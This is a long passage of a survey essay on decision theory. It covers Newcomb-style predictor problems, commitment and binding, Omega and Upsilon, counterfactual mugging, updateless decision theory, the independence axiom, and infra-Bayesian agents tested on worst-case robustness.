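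For DC3, Schwarz uses two buttons that the agent can press in turn. If a perfect predictor expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If it expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. At the start, the only plan she can settle on is to press both. If she meant to press only the first, she would see that pressing neither paid more. After she presses the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible, so she can settle on leaving the second button alone, which pays $12. Best-equilibrium CDT requires this because settling on pressing it would pay only $10.

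Schwarz proves DC4 under two assumptions. The first is that the agent always knows what she would choose later if she made a given choice now. The second is that she is certain that, if she took the first step of a plan she is sure to follow, she would take the remaining steps. The unusual cases in the table arise because the first assumption fails when two later options are equally good and she doesn't know which she would pick.

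In the discussion below Schwarz's post, Gallow offers a case that seems to violate even the weaker principles. The agent first picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, arranged in a circle. She can then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A reliable predictor put nothing in the box it expected her to end up with, $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the third.

Picking the final box at the start saves $60, so any plan that includes an exchange is worse. But suppose she has picked A, and let *x* be her probability that she will keep it. Under CDT, keeping it is worth $100*x* − $100 and exchanging it is worth $100*x* − $60. Exchanging is worth $40 more at every value of *x*, so she pays $60 for a box that is probably empty. She therefore would not carry out any plan that she could rationally choose at the start.

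Schwarz replies that she can't rationally choose any of the plans and can only remain undecided or pick a box at random. If the predictor couldn't foresee which box she would pick, the three predictions are equally likely, each box is worth nothing on average, and she should keep hers. If the predictor could foresee it, Schwarz concedes that she should pay for the exchange. He says this doesn't refute DC3 or DC4, because they apply only if she learns nothing relevant between the two stages, and here she learns which box she picked. Gallow had read that condition as excluding only surprises.

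Schwarz still finds the case worrying. If the agent picks a box at random and hasn't yet looked at the result, she prefers to keep it. But if she learned which box she had, she would prefer to exchange it, whether it was A, B or C. Evidentialists face the same failure of verdicts to carry over in the case with the light, and here it affects a causalist.

### Binding oneself in advance

In several of these cases, an agent would do better if she could bind herself in advance to her later choices. In Newcomb Insurance, however, a causalist would lose $50 by doing so. Frank Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne concluded from similar cases that the theories aren't at fault. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the idea behind this the Binding Principle, which says that counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves.

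Their example is an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. But if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be thrown out of Eden and lose 10 units. Taking any single piece doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

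Meacham rejects the principle because a problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem. The fact that she would have done fine with the option to bind herself doesn't excuse the advice she gets when she lacks it. A weaker principle is more plausible, namely that a bad result doesn't count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid these results. Meacham describes one, *committal decision theory*, which ranks complete strategies by the agent's initial beliefs and values and then requires the act that the best strategy prescribes. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do, even if she never made a plan.

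This theory has strange consequences of its own. An agent who follows its evidential version and sees that the opaque box is empty will still take only that box. The theory also implies that an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at a bar without drinking should go, even if she believes she will drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

Binding also helps evidentialists more than causalists. An EDT agent could bind herself to one-boxing at any time before she looks in the box. A CDT agent would have to do so before the prediction was made, and Meacham imagines a case where that happened before she was born. She could then never have influenced the prediction, so she takes both boxes even with perfect powers of commitment.

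This is also a problem for the view that Newcomb's problem is just a case of the time inconsistency economists study in central banking. A central bank may want to promise low inflation and then, once people expect it, gain by breaking the promise. Similarly, the argument goes, an agent should commit to one-boxing before the prediction and take both boxes after it, and people disagree because they are thinking of different times. This describes a CDT agent well enough if she hears about the boxes before the prediction. But evidentialists and causalists still disagree when the prediction was made before she was born, so that she could not have committed before it. The view also assumes that two-boxing is right after the prediction, which evidentialists deny.

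An agent who doesn't know which predictor she faces may also not know whether it has acted yet. Suppose she follows CDT and can bind herself to one-boxing now, and let *r* be the probability that a 90% reliable forecaster has yet to make its prediction. If the prediction is still to come, binding herself raises her expected winnings from $101,000 to $900,000. If it has already been made, binding herself costs her $1,000. She should bind herself if *r* is above 1/800. If she doesn't, and later faces the boxes certain that the prediction has been made, she should take both under CDT.

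## Predictors that respond to what the agent would do in other setups

Version 1 of the transfer principle is a theorem for EDT when the agent's choice is no evidence about the setup. The proof assumes that an act's outcome in one setup doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in another. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, invented a predictor that violates this assumption.

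### Omega and Upsilon

On LessWrong, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is usually a superintelligence called Omega. Upsilon is a second being that offers the same two boxes. It puts $2,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take one box from Upsilon but would have taken both if she had met Omega instead. Otherwise it leaves the box empty.

Suppose both beings predict perfectly, and the agent will meet exactly one of them and know which. Let *w* be the probability that the agent meets Omega.

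| Policy | If she meets Omega | If she meets Upsilon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box from Omega, both from Upsilon | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 + $999,000*w* |
| Both from Omega, one from Upsilon | $1,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 − $1,999,000*w* |
| One box from either | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000*w* |
| Both from either | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policy includes one-boxing with Omega only if *w*, the probability of meeting Omega, is above about 0.667. If the two beings are equally likely, the policy of one-boxing with Omega is worth $500,500 and the policy of two-boxing with Omega is worth $1,000,500. So to choose the best policy, the agent needs to know how likely she was to meet each being, even if she has a full description of Omega.

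An EDT agent who waits until she meets one of the predictors follows the first policy whatever *w* is. She takes one box from Omega, because doing so is evidence that the opaque box is full. If she meets Upsilon instead, she knows what she would have done with Omega, concludes that the opaque box is empty, and takes both. At *w* = 1/2, she gets $500,000 less on average than she would with the best policy. Under version 3, she should take both boxes from Omega and leave with $1,000, for the sake of money she would have received from Upsilon.

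Her best act with Omega also depends on whether she can recognise it. If she can't tell the two beings apart, she has to treat them alike, so Upsilon will never pay her. She should then take one box if *w* is above 1/1000. At *w* = 1/2, her best plan is to take both boxes from Omega if she will know whom she has met, and one box if she won't.

One reply on the forum was that an agent who has met Omega can ignore Upsilon. Omega lets her choose after she has learned that Omega exists, whereas Upsilon rewards her for a choice she would have made without knowing about Upsilon. No agent can do well against every being like Upsilon, because for each one there might be an anti-Upsilon that rewards the opposite behaviour. The same objection applies to Pascal's argument for believing in God, since a god might reward disbelief.

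The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. Let *u* be the probability of meeting Upsilon, and let *v* be the probability of meeting an anti-Upsilon, which pays $2,000,000 to people who take one box from it and would have taken one from Omega. Planning to take one box from Omega is then better if

999,000*w* > 1,999,000(*u* − *v*)

which means that Upsilon's lead over its opposite has to be less than about half of Omega's own probability.

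The reply was that these must be the probabilities the agent had before she met anyone. If she sets *w* to 1 because Omega is standing in front of her, she is no longer comparing policies by their average over all the beings she might have met. This seems right, but she may know a lot before the meeting. If she knows of a hundred earlier games with Omega and nobody has ever seen an Upsilon, *w* is already close to 1. Upsilon is a serious problem only for an agent who must choose her policy without using that evidence either.

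### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) has only one predictor, but the agent's payoff after one result of a coin toss depends on what she would do after the other. Omega, which is known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

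Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply loses $100. An EDT agent who would take one box in Newcomb's problem refuses here, and so does a CDT agent. Paying can't cause heads, and it isn't evidence of heads to someone who has seen tails. Nesov also removes the usual ways out. The agent had no warning and so couldn't bind herself, and she will never meet Omega again.

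A reader offered a more familiar version. A company is selling its last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would say you owe Bob $100, but you also have a friendship with him to protect and may want him to do the same again. The story also doesn't include the condition that Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him.

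Those who would pay Omega argue that if the coin had landed heads, and Omega had said it was keeping the $10,000 because the agent would have refused to pay, she would have wished she were the kind of person who pays. To be that kind of person, she has to pay when the coin lands tails. Their opponents answer that the game is over, and that losing $100 now won't gain her anything in a branch that didn't happen. The payers rely on dynamic consistency and the refusers on separability, and each side rejects the other's principle.

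The case for paying also relies on a probability that the agent no longer holds. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where people who would pay get the 0.5. Having seen tails, the agent gives heads a probability of zero, so the 0.5 has to be her earlier opinion. At these stakes, the policy of paying is better whenever her earlier probability of heads was above 1/101, so the exact value isn't crucial. But she still has to decide which of her earlier opinions to use. If she had known for years that this coin nearly always lands tails, she would have had no reason to adopt the policy.

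A commenter called Caspian then added No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose No-mega turns up with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega turns up and tosses the coin. Paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so the policy of paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. (Another commenter's answer was 9/29, or 31%, because that calculation made the prize ten times the payment instead of a hundred times.)

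Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied that it matters what No-mega asks. An agent who has never heard of No-mega has no reason to refuse Omega, so she can't earn a reward for refusing in ignorance. If No-mega asks what she would do if she knew about No-mega, she can take that into account and get the money. This answers the charge that she reasoned badly, but an agent who knows about both beings still needs a value for *p*.

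Another commenter described the difficulty as a dilemma. If the agent uses only what she knew before anyone appeared, she has to take No-mega seriously even with Omega in front of her. If she uses everything she knows now, she knows that the coin landed tails and should keep her $100. To pay Omega while dismissing No-mega because Omega has appeared, she would have to use the news of who appeared but ignore the news of how the coin landed, and she would need a reason for treating them differently. She could avoid the dilemma by arguing that No-mega was always much less likely than Omega, but she would have to defend that claim about her earlier probabilities separately for every predictor of this kind.

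### Not knowing whether one is the simulation

Some people who would pay Omega give a reason that doesn't involve caring about branches that didn't happen. Omega might predict the agent's choice by simulating her in detail. If so, someone who seems to see tails could be the simulation, in which case her agreeing to pay earns the $10,000. She is then uncertain about where she is, as well as about what the world is like.

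Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, argued that independence doesn't make sense when an agent is unsure where she is within a single world. Independence is plausible for ordinary uncertainty because only one possible world is actual, so what would happen in the others shouldn't affect what we want in this one. But when the agent is unsure of her location, all the places she might be are real, and what happens in one can affect the value of what happens in another.

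In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a working vaccine. If exactly one vaccine works and you don't know which, pressing C guarantees success, while A and B each have a 50% chance, because your copy will press whatever you press.

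Expected utility theory requires a value for each result at each place. But "I get vaccine A" has no value of its own here, because it is useful if the other person gets B and useless if the other person also gets A. We can instead describe the result for both people at once, but that result is the same whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being the original no longer affects the calculation. Dai's argument therefore shows that we can't treat "I am the original" and "I am the copy" like two results of a coin toss. It doesn't refute independence for uncertainty about which vaccine works.

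This matters for an agent who doesn't know how her predictor works. Suppose she follows CDT, faces the usual Newcomb boxes, and cares only about the real agent's money. With probability *z*, the predictor runs one simulation of her and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. Otherwise, it uses a method that her choice can't affect. If she and any simulation act alike, one-boxing earns the real agent an extra $1,000,000 with probability *z* and always costs her $1,000, so it is better if *z* is above 1/1000.

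To get the same answer from her own point of view, she needs a probability that she is the simulation. There are two natural ways to assign one:

- *Counting copies:* weight each copy by the probability of the world it is in. The simulation then has a weight of *z* and the real agent a weight of 1, so she is the simulation with probability *z*/(1 + *z*).
- *Splitting worlds:* divide each world's probability equally among the copies in it. She is then the simulation with probability *z*/2.

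If she credits the simulation with the whole $1,000,000, counting copies gives the right threshold of 1/1000, but splitting worlds gives about 1/500.

A variant of counterfactual mugging reverses this. On tails, Omega asks for $101. On heads, it runs two identical simulations of the agent being asked, and pays $100 if they agree to pay. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. Counting copies makes her 2/3 likely to be a simulation, so paying seems to be worth

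2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

and she pays. The mistake is that each simulation takes credit for the same $100. Splitting worlds gives the correct loss of 50 cents. So neither method is right in both cases if she values the results one place at a time, whereas adding up what happens to the real agent works in both. This supports Dai's suggestion that the probability of being in a particular place may only have a meaning as part of a larger decision theory.

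The simulation argument is a limited defence of paying. If Omega predicts people from a questionnaire, nobody who sees tails is a simulation, so an agent who pays only because she might be one will keep her $100. In the original problem, she would miss out on a policy worth $4,950.

### Independence over policies and over acts

In the discussion below Dai's post, Nesov argued that independence fails for every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents will come to exist. Each can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other values. Each can expect half a unit of what it values if both produce for themselves, but one and a half units if each produces for the other, knowing that the other would do the same.

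Dai later developed *updateless decision theory*, partly in response to this discussion. An updateless agent chooses a policy using her prior, the probabilities she had before observing anything. She then follows that policy whatever she observes, so she pays in counterfactual mugging.

According to *On The Independence Axiom*, agents like this violate independence, because the value of what they do on heads depends on what they do on tails. It quotes a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who called expected utility maximisation "a mistake". He objected that every argument for it assumes that once people make an observation, they stop caring about the worlds where it went differently.

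But paying Omega doesn't violate independence, which applies only to mixtures that share a component. In counterfactual mugging, the two policies have nothing in common:

| | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

The agent who pays ranks these two lotteries by their expected value, which is consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. She seems to violate independence only if we look at the tails column alone, where she prefers losing $100 to losing nothing, but she is in fact violating separability. The same is true of the two agents who trade, since each one's decision affects what it gets in the other branch.

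Benja Fallenstein defended independence at the level of policies in 2012. As *On The Independence Axiom* describes the argument, Fallenstein imagines a genie who surveys every complete plan, covering every possible situation, and picks the one with the best distribution of outcomes. If one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive to you, and the other result would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. This applies the reasoning of Savage's businessman to whole plans.

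Garrabrant rejects independence even at this level. In Garrabrant's example, Alice would rather live in Atlanta and her husband Bob would rather live in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California. He would like living there much more than in either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They decide to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob already does so well in the 80% of cases where he gets it.

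To put numbers on this, suppose the couple rank plans by multiplying Alice's expected score by Bob's:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

California scores 2 for Alice and 6 for Bob. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but prefer the mixture containing Atlanta to the one containing Boston. The 80% chance of California is the same in both mixtures, so this is a real violation of independence, unlike paying Omega. Nobody can exploit it by waiting for the job to fall through and then charging them a penny to switch to Boston, because they still count the worlds where Bob got the job and so are content with Atlanta.

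A defender of independence can reply that "Atlanta, after Bob had a fair chance of California" is a different outcome from plain "Atlanta". Fallenstein says something similar about a parent who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets the car. If the parent cares about how the decision was made, that belongs in the description of the outcome. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that with enough redescription, no behaviour could violate the axiom. The objection is fair against someone who redescribes outcomes whenever a violation appears, but it doesn't apply if the couple would say in advance that they value fairness between them.

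Nesov doubts that updateless agents need expected utility at all. The usual arguments for it show that without it, an agent's decisions conflict with one another. An agent who settles everything by choosing one policy makes only one decision, so there are no other decisions for it to conflict with. However, Nesov also thinks it is natural to want some coherence among an agent's separate actions, and takes this as a reason to question updatelessness. A defender of expected utility could add that even an agent who chooses only once can say what she would have chosen from a different set of policies, and we can ask whether those choices are consistent.

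Dai's original account of the theory used expected utility, including for uncertainty about mathematics, but Dai described this as a placeholder. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai says that what should replace it is still an open problem, as far as Dai knows. So being updateless doesn't by itself commit an agent to accepting or rejecting independence. If she accepts it, her preferences over lotteries determine her choice of policy, once she knows which lottery each policy would give her. To know that, she needs a prior over all the predictors she might have met.

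### Success in a world of many predictors

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that one-boxers' greater wealth, which evidentialists often cite, doesn't generalise to other setups. When EDT agents can see into both boxes, they take both, so an accurate predictor usually leaves them with $1,000. Someone whose theory told them to take one box even then would be richer, and could ask evidentialists why they aren't rich, just as evidentialists ask causalists.

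Greene proposes that we evaluate decision theories the way a pharmacist tests drugs, by varying one thing and observing the average result. If we vary the act and hold fixed whatever it can't influence, two-boxing earns an extra $1,000. If we instead vary the theory the agent follows, starting from a time when the theory could still influence the prediction, theories that recommend one-boxing earn more. On this view, people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they disagree about what to vary.

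For the test to be fair, Greene requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and that the rewards not depend on which theory they follow as such. A demon who kills everyone who believes in CDT, for example, would not be a fair test of CDT. Newcomb's predictor is allowed because it responds only to what people will take, not to why they take it. Upsilon also responds to what they would have taken from someone else, but it is allowed for the same reason.

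If every agent meets Omega, theories that recommend one-boxing with Omega do best. If half of them meet Upsilon, theories that recommend two-boxing with Omega do better by $500,000 on average. A theory can do well in both populations only if its advice about Omega depends on how common Upsilon is. An updateless theory has this feature, provided the agent's prior matches the actual frequencies. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

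The choice of prior causes trouble even without Upsilon. Greene examines Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do, judging by her initial beliefs. Suppose a predictor acts at noon on 1 July 2017. In the causal version of the theory, the best strategy depends on whether noon has passed, as it did for the CDT agent who could bind herself. But an agent stripped of all her evidence doesn't know the time, and it is hard to say what probability she should give to its being before noon on that day. With a nearly perfect predictor, she should take one box if this probability is above about 0.001 and both boxes otherwise. Dai thought that this kind of uncertainty, about where one is in time, had no clear meaning outside a larger theory.

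The evidential version avoids this problem, but Greene objects that it would tell Susan not to smoke in the lesion example. Greene mentions *functional decision theory* as a possible solution. The agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure had a different output, so it doesn't matter whether the prediction comes before or after her choice. This theory may remove the question of what time it is, but an agent who might meet Upsilon would still need to know how likely she was to do so.

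### When the agent has no probabilities for the setups

The contributor who invented Upsilon thought any probability of meeting it would be little better than a guess, so an agent might refuse to assign one. Economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, handles it by judging each policy on its worst expected result across the possibilities the agent can't weigh against each other.

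Under this rule, an agent with no idea whether the forecaster or the coin filled the box should one-box. Using probabilities conditional on the act, one-boxing is worth at least $500,000 in either case, while two-boxing could be worth as little as $101,000.

With Omega and Upsilon, the rule is much less helpful. Three of the four policies in the table above guarantee exactly $1,000, and the fourth, taking one box whichever being she meets, guarantees nothing. The rule excludes only that policy and ranks the other three equally. If the agent can choose a policy at random, and both beings can foresee the result, she can do better by choosing "one box from Omega, both from Upsilon" about two thirds of the time and "both from Omega, one from Upsilon" otherwise. She can then expect about $667,000 whichever being she meets.

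An agent who judges bets by their worst case must also give up the sure-thing principle. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on black might have no chance, so the agent prefers red. Now suppose both bets also win on yellow. The bet on red or yellow might still have only a 1/3 chance, but the bet on black or yellow has a 2/3 chance, so she switches. The sure-thing principle rules out this switch, because the change affects only what the bets pay on yellow, and there the two bets pay the same as each other both before and after it.

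Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built simple computer agents that follow this approach. When an observation rules out part of the possible future, their agents don't discard its value. They add it to a running constant, so that judgments after the observation stay consistent with judgments before it. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who kept accounts like this after seeing tails would value the policy of paying at

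0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950

where the $5,000 is half of the $10,000 she would have received on heads. This affects her choice only if she works out the constant separately for each policy, since adding $5,000 to both would leave refusing $50 ahead.

Aryal and colleagues also tested an agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the other. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below, which is the most profitable policy. This shows that the agent can respond to a predictor that reads its policy. But the agent knew the accuracy and all the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't test what it would do if it were unsure about the predictor.

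Their most relevant experiment has no predictor. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines in a world that is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the machine that wins more often also has a small chance of costing 1,000 points. Aryal and colleagues measured how far each agent fell short of someone who knew everything about the world:

| | Median shortfall of the worst-case agent | Median shortfall of an agent using probabilities |
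|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds are risky, and the second agent believes this | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% of worlds are risky, but the second agent believes 1% are | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% of worlds are risky, and the second agent believes this | 39.6 | 0.4 |

Refusing to assign probabilities protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but made it too cautious when the danger was rare. An agent unsure which predictor she faces could expect a similar trade-off if one possible predictor would cause her a far larger loss than the others. Upsilon poses a different problem, because the worst result is the same whether the agent meets Upsilon or Omega, and she must give up one prize to be eligible for the other.
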